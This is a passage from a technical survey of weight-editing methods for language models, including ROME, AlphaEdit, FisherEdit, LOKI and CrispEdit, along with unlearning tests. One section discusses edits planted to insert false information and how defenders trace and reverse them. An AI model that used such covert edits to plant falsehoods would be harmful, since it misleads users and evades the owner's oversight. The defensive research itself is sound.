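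The argument about locality is weaker still. An average cosine of 0.04 between subjects is a poor guide to the overlap between close neighbours such as the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre, which a specificity test uses. Small overlaps also add up. If 1,000 edits each applied 4 percent of their change to an unrelated subject, in unrelated directions, the total change to that subject would typically be about 1.3 times the size of a single edit.

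Oskin tested the covariance term directly by replacing it with the identity matrix in a rank-one edit of a 12-layer model. The edit still raised the target token to fifth place in the intended context, but everywhere else it promoted the token seventy times as far as an edit with the covariance term did. Oskin's edits used single common tokens as triggers, while Liu and colleagues studied named subjects in a much larger model, so both results could be correct. But Oskin's result and the measurements of shared key components are good reasons to keep the covariance term in ordinary edits.

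### From a steering direction to a rank-one edit

The output direction of an edit can also come from a model's own behaviour. *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) starts from a steering vector, which is the average output of an attention or MLP block in responses that show some trait, such as refusing a harmful request, minus the average in responses that don't. Steering normally adds this vector to the model's activations while it generates text, but *Steer2Edit* uses it to change the weights of individual attention heads and MLP units.

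For a component with output weights W and a steering vector scaled to length 1, here called s, the edit is

M = λ s (Wᵀs)ᵀ / ‖Wᵀs‖

Sun and colleagues derive the two directions separately. The output direction must be s for the edit to add nothing perpendicular to s. They choose the input direction so that the edit is strongest on the inputs for which the component already writes most along s, which gives Wᵀs.

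Since s(Wᵀs)ᵀ equals s(sᵀW), Steer2Edit's update is the output-side edit from the previous sections, with s in place of the averaged unembedding direction. It strengthens or weakens what each component already writes along s, rather than choosing a new trigger as ROME does.

Unlike the centroid edit, this edit gives each component its own strength λ, which depends on g, the cosine between s and the component's output for its average input. Components with |g| below a threshold stay unchanged, and for the others, the size of λ grows with how far |g| exceeds the threshold. With a threshold of 0.2 and a scale of 0.3, a head with g = 0.5 gets λ = 1, one with g = −0.3 gets λ = −0.33, and one with g = 0.1 gets no edit. A positive λ amplifies a component that usually pushes towards the trait, and a negative λ weakens one that usually pushes against it.

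When performance on unrelated tasks was equal, Steer2Edit beat the best of three steering methods by an average of 17.2 percent on refusing jailbreak prompts, 9.8 percent on truthfulness and 12.2 percent on shortening the model's reasoning. Sun and colleagues tried several settings on validation data and report the best ones.

The edits for refusal and truthfulness were mostly in a few attention heads, while those for shorter reasoning were spread over many MLP units. Sun and colleagues take this as evidence of where the model encodes each behaviour. This interpretation may be wrong, because Wang and Veitch could make a model more truthful by editing randomly chosen heads.

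### Installing an association in one unit

ROME finds its value by gradient descent and estimates its covariance from a large sample of text. Oskin's installation experiment, mentioned in the first section, needs neither step. It tries to make a model predict token B after token A. The key is the average state entering the MLP when A is the current token, minus the average over other tokens. The value is B's unembedding row minus the average row. Oskin writes the key into the input row of one spare unit and the value into its output column. The spare unit is the one with the smallest activations on ordinary text, so overwriting it destroys little.

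In the main result, token B moved from rank 578 to rank 1 where token A occurred and hardly moved elsewhere (778 to 782), while held-out loss rose by a quarter of one percent. Stronger settings brought no further improvement and eventually raised the loss by 50 percent. Across all the token pairs, layers and strengths that Oskin tried, 32 percent of the edits put B in the top ten after A without promoting it elsewhere or raising the loss by as much as 10 percent. That figure includes many settings that were too weak or too strong.

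Making the same edit in a single attention channel took eight times the strength and raised the loss by about 10 percent, because attention averages over positions and dilutes the signal from A. Only 10 percent of the attention edits met the same criteria.

Oskin also compared the unit with rank-one edits to the whole MLP output matrix in layer 10. In the last column, a number below 1 means the edit also made B more likely where A did not occur.

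| Edit | Rank reached after A | Rise in loss (nats) | B's rank elsewhere, relative to before |
|---|---|---|---|
| One spare unit | top ten | 0.0016 | 1.02 |
| Rank-one, value from the unembedding | top ten | 0.0681 | 0.81 |
| Rank-one, value from gradient descent (ROME) | first | 0.611 | 0.80 |

The unit had about one-fortieth the side effects of the rank-one edit with the simpler value. ROME had far larger side effects but also reached first place, so its figure is not directly comparable with the other two. The unit's advantage probably comes partly from its nonlinearity, which keeps it nearly inactive on inputs that match the key poorly. A rank-one edit to the output matrix has no such threshold, so its effect is proportional to the input's overlap with its trigger.

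The test is narrow, however. It used a model that Oskin trained with the GPT-2 small architecture, and the installed associations link pairs of common tokens. Because these triggers occur throughout ordinary text, any edit that uses them looks more disruptive than an edit to the subjects ROME usually targets, which text rarely mentions. Each installed association also uses up a spare unit, so the method may not extend to thousands of facts.

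An installed unit can also respond to something earlier in the text. Oskin added an attention head in layer 8 that marks positions with a randomly chosen direction, and a unit in layer 10 that detects the mark and promotes a target token. In one example, the head marked the word "did", and "good" rose from rank 920 to rank 3 at the marked positions, while the loss rose by 0.111 nats. When Oskin made the prediction depend on a word earlier in the text, at least one setting brought the target into the top ten for 96 percent of the combinations tried, but only 54 percent had a setting that did so while raising the loss by less than 10 percent.

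### How much of a written direction survives

Reading a value straight from the unembedding only makes sense if the written direction reaches the unembedding. In one test, Oskin added a small vector to the residual stream at a tenth of the positions and measured the cosine between that vector and the resulting change at the end of the network. The earlier figures are these cosines, about 0.1 for early layers and up to 0.8 for late ones. For a vector added before layer 11, the cosine was as low as 0.33 for some kinds of direction.

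The early vector persists, but in response to it, later layers add changes that point in other directions. A vector added before layer 3 had a cosine of 0.89 with the total change one layer later and 0.25 nine layers later. Early additions also spread to other positions. When a vector was added at the start of the network, the typical change at unedited positions was 40 percent as large as at edited ones, compared with 4 percent when it was added before the last layer.

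Random directions survived best at every depth, since no part of the model has learned to respond to them, but a direction can survive without affecting predictions. Only unembedding directions produced a change that was more concentrated than chance in the 64 leading directions of the unembedding, and this concentration grew in later layers.

These results suggest why ROME and MEMIT search for their values by gradient descent. They edit early or middle layers, where an unembedding row would be a poor predictor of the final effect, and gradient descent accounts for how the later layers respond. An edit in the last third of the network can use the unembedding row directly, but by then the model may already have moved information about the subject to other positions.

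### What an edit leaves in the weights

A ROME edit is easy to find for anyone with the original model. Subtracting the old matrix from the new one gives a rank-one matrix whose columns are all multiples of r and whose rows are all multiples of C⁻¹k. Multiplying a row by C gives the direction of the key, which one could compare with the keys of candidate subjects. However, people who download an edited model may not have the original, and someone may have edited it to plant false information.

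Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, tried to recover the inserted answer from the edited matrix alone. They made 600 ROME edits, each in a fresh copy of the model, and trained one layer to output the inserted answer when the edited matrix was in place. The input was always the same five meaningless tokens, so information about the answer had to come from the matrix. The trained layer output the right answer for most new edits, including edits about kinds of fact absent from the training data.

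The method shows that the weights contain the answer, but it is less practical than it sounds because the training examples were edits to the original matrix. A defender who had that matrix could just subtract it from the edited one instead.

Reversing an edit does not require the original weights. An edit that makes one answer dominate can be large compared with the rest of the matrix, in which case it appears among the matrix's strongest singular directions. Youssef and colleagues removed up to 15 of the strongest rank-one components from the edited matrix, then checked whether the model's next token was the same as before the edit.

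| Model | Inserted answer recovered, new kinds of fact | Original token restored, 1 piece removed | Original token restored, best result | Inserted answer remaining at best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 99.7% | 87.1% | 94.5% | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 94.4% | 32.3% | 80.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 91.2% | 5.5% | 80.0% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.5% | 31.9% | 62.9% | 26.1% |

In GPT-2 XL, the strongest piece nearly matched the edit, and their most similar rows had a cosine similarity of 0.98. In Llama 3, the cosine similarity was only 0.20, and the edit was spread over several pieces. Removing 15 pieces gave nearly the same results as removing the best number for each model, so a defender would not need to know that number in advance.

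Removing the strongest pieces of a matrix did little measured damage in three of the four models. The average KL divergence from the original model on the edited prompts fell from 10.1 to 0.6 nats in Llama 3 and from 6.0 to 0.01 in GPT-2 XL. In Qwen2.5 it was still 1.5. On six general tasks, Llama 3 did about as well after the reversal as the edited model did before it, but this comparison did not include the original model.

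A model may also contain useful edits that its owner wants to keep. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) made 100 edits to a model and tried to reverse 50 of them. Removing the strongest pieces entirely also destroyed most of the edits meant to stay. In Llama 3 with ROME edits from CounterFact, only 31 percent of those edits still gave the same next token.

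Their method instead learns which entries of the strongest singular vectors to shrink. With ROME, it restored the original token for 76 percent of the edits it was meant to reverse and kept the edited token for 84 percent of the rest. With MEMIT, which spreads its edits over several layers, these figures were 59 and 55 percent. Editing the chosen facts back with AlphaEdit restored as many tokens for both ROME and MEMIT, and it preserved more of the other edits, 91 percent for ROME and 77 percent for MEMIT. On zsRE, however, the learned method usually preserved more of the other edits than editing back did.

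## Protecting other knowledge by restricting input directions

ROME and MEMIT penalise edits that respond to ordinary inputs, but do not prevent such responses. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), whose update formula SUIT borrows, is designed to prevent them by restricting each weight change to input directions that the knowledge to be preserved does not use. If such directions exist, an edit restricted to them cannot disturb that knowledge, however large the edit is. Later studies have questioned whether these directions exist and how much of AlphaEdit's success depends on them.

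### How AlphaEdit works

AlphaEdit changes the same MLP output matrices as MEMIT. For each matrix W, it takes four steps:

1. Run 100,000 randomly chosen facts from Wikipedia through the model and collect their keys as the columns of a matrix K₀.
2. Decompose the key covariance K₀K₀ᵀ into perpendicular directions. The eigenvalue of each direction measures how much of the keys' squared length lies along it.
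3. Discard every direction with an eigenvalue above 0.01. The matrix P projects onto the directions that remain.
4. Find the best edit of the form MP, which responds only to the remaining directions.

The second step uses the covariance K₀K₀ᵀ because it is much smaller than K₀ and has the same unused directions. If K₀K₀ᵀx = 0, then xᵀK₀K₀ᵀx = ‖K₀ᵀx‖² = 0, so x is perpendicular to every preserved key.

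For the fourth step, let K hold the keys of the new edits, R the requested changes and K_p the keys of earlier edits. AlphaEdit minimises

‖MPK − R‖² + ‖MPK_p‖² + λ‖MP‖²

The first term fits the new facts, the second protects earlier edits, and the third, the regularisation term, keeps the weight change small. The solution is

MP = RKᵀP(K_pK_pᵀP + KKᵀP + λI)⁻¹

MEMIT's penalty for disturbing ordinary keys is gone, because the projection is supposed to make it unnecessary. With an exact null space, the proof takes two lines:

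- PK₀ = 0, because every direction that P keeps is perpendicular to every preserved key.
- (W + MP)K₀ = WK₀ + M(PK₀) = WK₀, so the outputs for those keys stay the same.

Restricting the input directions protects the preserved associations only "at the edited linear map", as *MuEdit* (2026) puts it. A text also contains tokens whose keys are not in the sample. The edit can change the residual stream at those tokens, and attention can then carry the change to other positions.

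The protected directions are directions in the MLP's hidden activations, not in the residual stream. For a rank-one edit uvᵀ, the projection P replaces the trigger v with Pv and leaves the output direction u unchanged. A single edit therefore has the same RSF in the prediction subspace with or without the projection.

After 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit had an efficacy of 98.9 percent and a specificity of 67.9 percent, compared with 65.7 and 51.6 percent for MEMIT. In GPT-J, MEMIT's efficacy was also high, at 98.6 percent, but its specificity was 63.6 percent, compared with 75.5 percent for AlphaEdit. AlphaEdit still did considerable damage to Llama 3, which had a specificity of 89.5 percent before editing.

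### Is there an unused space?

The earlier landmark example shows why an exact null space may not exist. Suppose the preserved keys are (3, −1) for the Louvre and (3, 0) for Notre-Dame. No direction in the plane is perpendicular to both, so requiring an exact null space would prevent any edit to the Eiffel Tower, whose key is (3, 1).

A threshold makes more directions available for edits by treating little-used ones as unused. The covariance of the two preserved keys has eigenvalues of about 18.5 and 0.49. With a threshold of 0.5, the method would allow edits along the second direction, roughly (0.17, 0.99). An edit along it that fully changed the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome would also apply 34 percent of the change to Notre-Dame and −32 percent to the Louvre.

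Liu, Liu and Li (2026) report in *BetaEdit* that real models are usually in the same position. The covariance typically has full rank, so the only vector perpendicular to all the preserved keys is zero. They measured leakage as the size of the change in the preserved outputs, ‖MPK₀‖, while making 2,000 edits to Llama 3. AlphaEdit's leakage grew steadily and was often larger than MEMIT's.

AlphaEdit is designed to prevent leakage, but it can leak more than a method that only discourages leakage, probably because it has no penalty for leakage within the directions it keeps. The threshold limits how much the preserved keys use each direction, but the leakage from thousands of slightly used directions can add up.

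The sample of keys is another source of error. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) points out that a projector estimated from a finite sample is only approximate. The language of the sample may matter too. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* found that, in Llama 3.1, the least-used key directions in English were at angles of more than 75 degrees to those in distant languages such as Hindi. A direction that English text barely uses may therefore be important in Hindi. However, the study measured how well edits carry over to other languages, not whether a projector based on English protects knowledge in those languages.

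### How much does the projection contribute?

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *FisherEdit* that AlphaEdit's projector in Llama 3 was close to the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Only a few dozen of the more than 14,000 directions exceeded the threshold.

This alone does not show that the projector is useless, because a few directions can account for much of the keys' squared length. Yang and colleagues tested the projector more directly by comparing results with and without it at the same regularisation strength λ. Efficacy, generalisation and specificity hardly differed over most of the range of λ they tried.

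Regularisation had a much larger effect. At λ = 0.00001, the updates grew by many orders of magnitude as editing continued, and the scores collapsed. At 0.0001, the size of the updates spiked occasionally, and from 0.001 upwards it stayed bounded. Within this stable range, varying λ between 0.001 and 1 changed the average of the three scores by at most 1.6 points in any of three models. Regularisation thus seems to work mainly by preventing the updates from growing out of control.

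The threshold could also be too lenient. Lowering it removes more directions, and in Llama 3 this raised specificity but sharply reduced efficacy and generalisation. Removing more of a key weakens its edit, because a single edit makes a fraction s/(λ + s) of the requested change, where k is the edited key and s = kᵀPk is its squared length after the projection. With λ = 1, an edit makes 90 percent of the change if its key keeps a squared length of 9, but 20 percent if it keeps 0.25.

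The size of this trade-off may depend on which directions the editor removes. SUIT removes directions that many subjects share, which improves specificity with little loss of efficacy. AlphaEdit's threshold is based only on how much the preserved keys use a direction, not on whether the direction helps to tell subjects apart.

### Collapse under long edit sequences

Leakage that is harmless after one edit can ruin a model after thousands of edits. The table shows AlphaEdit's efficacy on CounterFact in Llama 3 8B, including results from Suresh and Hariharan (2026), *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, and Lyu, Gu and colleagues (2025), *EvoEdit*.

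| Study | Edits | Facts per batch | An edit succeeds if the new answer | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 2,000 | 100 | beats the old one | 98.9% |
| Suresh and Hariharan | 2,000 | 100 | beats the old one | 99.3% |
| Suresh and Hariharan | 5,000 | 100 | beats the old one | 49.0% |
| Suresh and Hariharan | 10,000 | 100 | beats the old one | 69.4% |
| Lyu and colleagues | 10,000 | 100 | beats the old one | 66.8% |
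| Liu and colleagues | 300 | 1 | is the top prediction | 97.3% |
| Liu and colleagues | 5,000 | 1 | is the top prediction | 0% |
| Liu and colleagues | 10,000 | 1 | is the top prediction | 0% |

The original result is reproducible at 2,000 edits but does not extend to 5,000. The scores of 49 and 0 percent may reflect the same kind of failure. A broken model that ranks the old and new answers at random scores about 50 percent when only those two are compared, and close to zero when the new answer must rank above the rest of the vocabulary.

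Batch size also differs between the studies. Editing one fact at a time requires 100 times as many updates as editing in batches of 100, and each update is computed without using the later facts. In Park and colleagues' test of SUIT, switching from batches of 100 to single edits roughly halved AlphaEdit's specificity in Llama 3. The regularisation strength also differs. Liu and colleagues set it to 10, while Yang and colleagues give AlphaEdit's published value as 1.

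The partial recovery between 5,000 and 10,000 edits is hard to explain. GPT-J recovered almost completely, from an efficacy of 48.3 percent to 97.8 percent, while GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 3B did not recover. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the evaluation is at fault. The results at 5,000 edits are somewhat suspect because all four models scored 48 to 49 percent. In the stricter test by Liu and colleagues, GPT-J still had an efficacy of 95.9 percent after 5,000 single edits and 82.6 percent after 10,000.

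The edits also lowered Llama 3's scores on tests unrelated to the edited facts. By 10,000 edits, its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had fallen from about 0.6 to 0.1. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, it had fallen from over 0.8 to below 0.1. After about 5,000 edits, performance also dropped sharply on XSTest, which checks that a model refuses unsafe requests but answers harmless ones that sound unsafe.

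Even at 2,000 edits, serious damage may not show up in the usual scores. Suresh and Hariharan matched the original efficacy, generalisation and specificity scores, but the edited models generated incoherent text. They traced part of the problem to the published code for generating text. Replacing that code improved the output of the unedited models but not the edited ones. They could not determine whether the code or the edits caused the remaining problem.

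AlphaEdit also failed on two newer models. Its efficacy on Gemma 2 2B was only 45.3 percent, possibly because that model normalises the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream. This cannot be the whole explanation, since AlphaEdit reached 99.5 percent on Olmo 3, which also normalises that output. On Phi-3 its efficacy was 48.9 percent, but the model had scored 46.4 percent before any editing, when it should have strongly preferred the old answers and scored much lower. The Phi-3 result may therefore reflect a problem with the evaluation more than a failure of AlphaEdit.

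### Why remembering past edits helps

AlphaEdit's second term, ‖MPK_p‖², penalises new edits that change the output for the keys of earlier edits. As expected, this preserves the earlier edits, but it also preserves the model's general abilities. Liu and colleagues explain the latter effect by the size of the accumulated weight change.

The squared size of a sum of updates is the sum of their squared sizes plus twice the sum of the inner products of all pairs. If 2,000 updates of equal size are perpendicular, their sum is about 45 times as large as one update. If every pair has a cosine of 0.05, the sum is about 450 times as large. Edits with similar keys produce updates that overlap in this way, and the memory term pushes each new update away from the keys that earlier updates use.

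Liu and colleagues prove that the memory term reduces the accumulated change if no two updates have a negative inner product. They also tested cruder ways to limit the change, such as doubling MEMIT's penalty or replacing the past keys with random ones. These reduced the change somewhat, but the edits worked less well. The benefit therefore depends on protecting the directions that past edits used.

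In one test on Llama 3, efficacy after 2,000 single edits was 95.6 percent with the memory term and zero without it. But when the edits used the key of the prompt's last token instead of the subject's, efficacy was zero even with the term. Many prompts end in the same word, such as "is", so their keys overlap too much to separate. Several edits to one subject would cause the same problem.

In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, all the methods based on keys and values, including MEMIT, had a memory term for past edits. After 5,000 CounterFact edits, MEMIT had an efficacy of 87.1 percent in Llama 3 and 85.3 percent in Qwen3-4B, while AlphaEdit's efficacy was zero in both. In GPT-J, AlphaEdit did better, with 95.9 percent to MEMIT's 74.5 percent. Some of AlphaEdit's original advantage may therefore have come from the memory term and not from the projection, although the outcome depends on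 the model.

BetaEdit combines the two approaches. It restores MEMIT's penalty on the preserved keys within the projected space, and every 1,000 edits it recomputes the projector to exclude directions that past edits use. After 10,000 edits to Llama 3, its efficacy was 73.2 percent. Without either the penalty or the updated projector, efficacy was zero. Specificity still fell by about half, from 21.8 percent before editing to 10.2 percent. (Both figures are low because this test requires the correct answer to be the model's top prediction.)

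EvoEdit updates the projector P after every batch. It finds the main directions of the new keys within the current editing space, collects them as the columns of a matrix Q, and replaces P with P − QQᵀ. Lyu and colleagues report that after 10,000 edits to Llama 3, EvoEdit had an efficacy of 98.3 percent and a specificity of 63.9 percent, compared with 66.8 and 51.8 percent for AlphaEdit. In a separate run with single edits, accuracy on the first 100 facts had fallen by 53 percent with AlphaEdit and by 2 percent with EvoEdit after 2,000 edits.

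Each edit with a new key direction removes up to one dimension from the space available for later edits. Keys in Llama 3 have 14,336 dimensions, so ten thousand edits could remove most of them, though EvoEdit ignores directions that the new keys barely use. EvoEdit protects earlier edits better than it protects the original knowledge, because it starts from a thresholded projector like AlphaEdit's.

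### Penalising changes to sensitive weights

Since regularisation seemed to matter more than projection, Yang and colleagues changed the regularisation. Their method, FisherEdit, has no projector and minimises

‖MK − R‖² + ‖MK_p‖² + λ Σᵢⱼ FᵢⱼMᵢⱼ²

Here Fᵢⱼ is the average squared gradient of the loss with respect to the weight in row i and column j, estimated from 1,000 MMLU questions. The penalty for changing a weight is larger if the model's predictions are more sensitive to it. Each row of M has its own exact solution, so the method needs no gradient descent at this stage.

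The penalty approximates the KL divergence between the predictions before and after the edit. This divergence is zero when M = 0 and cannot be negative, so it has no first-order term. For small changes,

KL ≈ ½ mᵀFm ≈ ½ Σᵢⱼ FᵢⱼMᵢⱼ²

where m lists all the entries of M and F is the full Fisher matrix, which averages the products of the gradients for every pair of weights. The second step keeps only the diagonal of F, because the full matrix would be far too large to store.

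That step loses information about how weights act together. Suppose two weights always have gradients of 1 and −1. Raising both by 1 doesn't change the predictions, while raising the first and lowering the second by 1 gives a KL divergence of about 2. The diagonal formula gives 1 in both cases. The derivation also assumes that the gradients come from answers sampled from the model, while FisherEdit uses the correct answers.

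Since the gradient for a single token is δᵢaⱼ, the squared gradient is large only if the input aⱼ is active and the predictions are sensitive to output i. FisherEdit therefore uses information from both the input and output sides of the matrix, while AlphaEdit's projection uses only the input side.

Yang and colleagues compared the methods on 975 CounterFact edits in batches of 100.

| Model | Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
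|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | AlphaEdit | 99.8% | 90.2% | 73.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | FisherEdit | 99.9% | 90.9% | 75.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | AlphaEdit | 100.0% | 64.2% | 66.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | FisherEdit | 99.9% | 71.1% | 66.7% |
| Olmo 3 7B | AlphaEdit | 99.5% | 75.8% | 72.8% |
| Olmo 3 7B | FisherEdit | 99.4% | 79.5% | 73.3% |

The gains are modest and mostly in generalisation. The specificity gain in Llama 3 is not robust. Over three runs with the edits in different orders, FisherEdit averaged 73.9 percent specificity and AlphaEdit 73.8 percent. FisherEdit's lead in generalisation grew to 2.5 points over the same runs. But on Cohen and colleagues' ripple benchmark, FisherEdit raised specificity in Olmo 3 from 33.4 to 42.3 percent.

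The Fisher values seem to contribute, since giving every weight in Llama 3 the same penalty lowered specificity from 75.7 to 72.2 percent and left the other two scores almost unchanged. Preparing FisherEdit took 18 minutes, compared with almost 11 hours for AlphaEdit. But the test stopped at about 1,000 edits, well before AlphaEdit collapses, so it does not show whether FisherEdit would keep working over a longer sequence. The finding that the projector hardly matters is also untested on longer sequences.

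### Using the weights or the loss to choose directions

Other methods also use a protected space but define it without preserved keys. *LOKI* (Eskandar, Sirera Perelló and colleagues, 2026) uses the null space of the weight matrix itself, meaning the input directions that the matrix maps to zero. An MLP output matrix must have such directions because it has more columns than rows. In Llama 3 8B, the null space has at least 10,240 dimensions, out of 14,336 input dimensions.

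Every row of a weight matrix's gradient is a linear combination of the matrix's inputs, so training doesn't change the weights along directions orthogonal to every input. Eskandar and colleagues conclude from this that the null space of the training inputs lies inside the null space of the weights. This holds only if the initial random weights no longer contribute anything along those directions. It is trivial if the inputs have full rank, because their null space then contains only the zero vector.

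Restricting an edit to the weights' null space does not guarantee preservation, because that space can be larger than the inputs' null space. For example, a matrix with the single row (1, 0) maps both (3, 0) and (3, 1) to 3. An edit along the second axis lies in the matrix's null space but still changes the output for (3, 1).

The projection nevertheless had a large effect. Eskandar and colleagues made 1,000 single edits from zsRE to Llama 3 by gradient descent. In the layers that AlphaEdit edits, adding the projection raised locality from 0.20 to 0.85 and the success rate from 0.66 to 0.78. This is compatible with the FisherEdit result, since LOKI's projector removes 4,096 dimensions while AlphaEdit's removes a few dozen, and the two methods compute their edits differently.

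For each edit, LOKI also chooses which layers to change, usually late ones. The full method had a success rate of 0.91 and a locality of 0.88, compared with 0.76 and 0.65 for AlphaEdit. But on a dataset of recent facts, GPT-J's locality after 75 edits was lower with LOKI (0.81) than with AlphaEdit (0.97).

In CrispEdit, Ikram and colleagues restrict edits to directions of low curvature, in which a small weight change hardly affects the loss on texts that represent the model's general abilities. An edit can therefore change a layer's output on common inputs, as long as that change has little effect on the model's predictions. They estimate curvature from the same averages of inputs and upstream gradients that Xiao and colleagues use.

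After 3,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, CrispEdit inserted more facts than AlphaEdit but did worse on neighbouring facts in CounterFact. Ikram and colleagues report these results:

| Dataset | Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | AlphaEdit | 94.3% | 72.0% | 69.1% |
| CounterFact | CrispEdit | 99.8% | 73.0% | 55.2% |
| zsRE | AlphaEdit | 86.7% | 77.8% | 32.4% |
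| zsRE | CrispEdit | 99.1% | 92.1% | 32.3% |

The choice of loss may explain the weak result on neighbouring facts. In *Understanding memorization via loss curvature*, the interpretability company Goodfire associates moderate curvature with computations that many inputs share, and low curvature with memorised content and rarely used patterns. A fact that seldom appears in the reference texts has little effect on their average loss, so the low-curvature space that CrispEdit treats as safe to edit may be where the model stores many of its rarer facts.

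## Whether suppressing a prediction removes the knowledge behind it

Suppose an edit stops a model from answering "basketball" when asked which sport a certain athlete plays. The model may still pick basketball from a list of four sports. Its middle layers may still represent the athlete as a basketball player, and a little retraining may bring the answer back. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, warns that gradient-based unlearning in general may suppress knowledge without deleting it.

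### Unlikely, unreachable or removed

A claim that a model has forgotten something can mean any of the following:

- The answer is unlikely on the original prompts. The centroid edit achieves this, and rerunning the prompts is enough to check it.
- The answer is also out of reach of other prompts. Paraphrases and multiple-choice questions test this.
- The weights no longer hold the information. One test trains a probe, a simple classifier that tries to read the answer from a layer's activations. Another retrains the model on half of the forgotten facts and asks about the other half.

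One way to test whether the knowledge remains is to retrain the model on half of the forgotten facts and check whether it recovers the other half. The retraining does not include the answers to that other half, so if they return, the weights must still have held them. This reasoning works only if the two halves are independent. If every forgotten athlete plays basketball, a model can learn to answer "basketball" from one half and give the same answer for the other.

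These tests can find surviving information but cannot prove that it is gone, because a better prompt or probe might still find it.

### Looking a fact up and putting it into words

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed et al., 2024) compares edits to different parts of a model using multiple-choice questions, probes and relearning. In this account, early MLP layers look up an athlete's sport and add it to the residual stream at the athlete's name. Later attention heads and MLPs extract the sport and turn it into an answer at the last token. An edit to the later components could block one route to the answer but leave the sport in the stream, where the model could still use it to answer another kind of prompt.

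Guo and colleagues used facts about 1,567 athletes in three sports and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. To find the lookup layers, they trained probes to predict an athlete's sport after each layer and chose the layers where accuracy rose quickly, roughly layers 2 to 8. For comparison, they chose components by causal tracing and by attribution patching, a faster approximation of it. Both methods rank components by their effect on the final answer, which tends to favour extraction over lookup. They then fine-tuned only the chosen components, with penalties for losing other facts and for predicting ordinary text less well. The table shows accuracy after they made a model forget the sport of every basketball player.

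| Components trained | Forgotten athletes, original prompt | Forgotten athletes, multiple choice | Other athletes | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup layers | 0.2% | 11.0% | 99.5% | 61.3% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 99.8% | 61.1% |
| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 100.0% | 60.2% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% | 99.4% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 98.5% | 59.5% |

With attribution patching, the model never gave the right answer to the original prompt but still chose it in 77 percent of multiple-choice questions. Training the lookup layers instead reduced that share to 11 percent, and training the whole model reduced it to about 20 percent.

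However, 11 percent is below the 25 percent expected from a model that had lost the information and was guessing among four sports. All the forgotten athletes play basketball and none of the other athletes do, so a model could get these scores by avoiding the answer "basketball" for every athlete.

Another task from Guo and colleagues rules out this shortcut. They trained the models to assign a wrong sport to each of 16 or 64 athletes from all three sports. When they edited the lookup layers, the models chose the new sport in multiple-choice questions over 40 percentage points more often than when they edited components chosen by causal tracing or trained the whole model.

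They then retrained the models on the correct sports of half of these athletes. This recovered up to 63 percent of the forgotten information about the other half after causal-tracing edits, and about 20 percent after lookup edits. But models resisted relearning nearly as well as those with lookup edits when they had trained everything, all the MLPs or a random selection of components. This is therefore stronger evidence against causal tracing than for the lookup layers. On CounterFact, relearning recovered at most 7 percent whichever components they had trained, so it did not distinguish between the methods.

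Probes could still read the original sport almost perfectly from the early layers after causal-tracing edits, and much less well after lookup edits. The design partly explains this difference, because an edit to a late layer cannot change the activations before it, and Guo and colleagues had used the same kind of probe to choose the lookup layers. The multiple-choice results are better evidence because they measure what the model does with the information that remains.

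Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing does little to predict where an edit will work. Guo and colleagues' results are consistent with this, but also suggest that choosing layers differently can make an edit work more reliably under other prompts.

### Does it matter which weights change?

A common way to make an image classifier unlearn a class is to update only the weights that seem most relevant to that class. One such method, SalUn, selects the weights with the largest gradients on images of the class. In *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) tested whether this selection helps. They trained ResNet-18, a small image classifier, to give random wrong labels to one class and correct labels to the rest. They updated either the half of the weights that SalUn selects, a random half, or all of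 them.

All three versions stopped predicting the forgotten class. Habbati and colleagues then averaged the internal activations of five images from that class and assigned new images to the class with the nearest average. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, this method recognised 93 to 94 percent of images from the forgotten class in all three versions, so the selection of weights made no measurable difference.

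Image classifiers are small enough to retrain from scratch without the class to be forgotten, which provides a reference model that is rarely practical to train for language models. The table compares SalUn with this reference and with a version that updated only the early layers. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, many of them similar.

| Model | CIFAR-10, five examples | CIFAR-10, probe | CIFAR-100, five examples | CIFAR-100, probe |
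|---|---|---|---|---|
| SalUn | 93.2% | 98.0% | 25.5% | 92.5% |
| Early layers only | 92.1% | 96.8% | 59.0% | 92.2% |
| Retrained without the class | 41.5% | 91.8% | 25.4% | 87.4% |

A probe recognised 91.8 percent of the images even in a model that had never been trained on the class, because features learned from other classes were enough to pick it out. The 98.0 percent for SalUn is only 6.2 points higher, so it is evidence that only a little knowledge of the class remained. Probe results for language models need a similar baseline but often lack one.

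On CIFAR-100, SalUn matched the retrained model on the five-example test but scored five points higher on the probe. An unlearned model can therefore match a retrained one on one test of its internal activations and still differ from it on another.

Habbati and colleagues attribute the equal results to where the gradient is largest. On CIFAR-10, the last two blocks of the network and its final classifier held about 92 percent of the forgetting gradient's squared size, so every selection of weights mainly changed the same late layers. But the gradient on the retained classes was just as concentrated there, at about 95 percent, so this concentration is not specific to forgetting. When they froze the last block and the classifier, accuracy on the forgotten class still fell to between 0 and 4 percent, so forgetting did not require changing those layers.

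They conclude that the training objective matters more than the choice of weights, and that the objective should act directly on the internal activations. Guo and colleagues found that the choice of components did matter, but they studied much larger language models and selected components differently, so the two studies do not contradict each other.

### Removing the direction of a class

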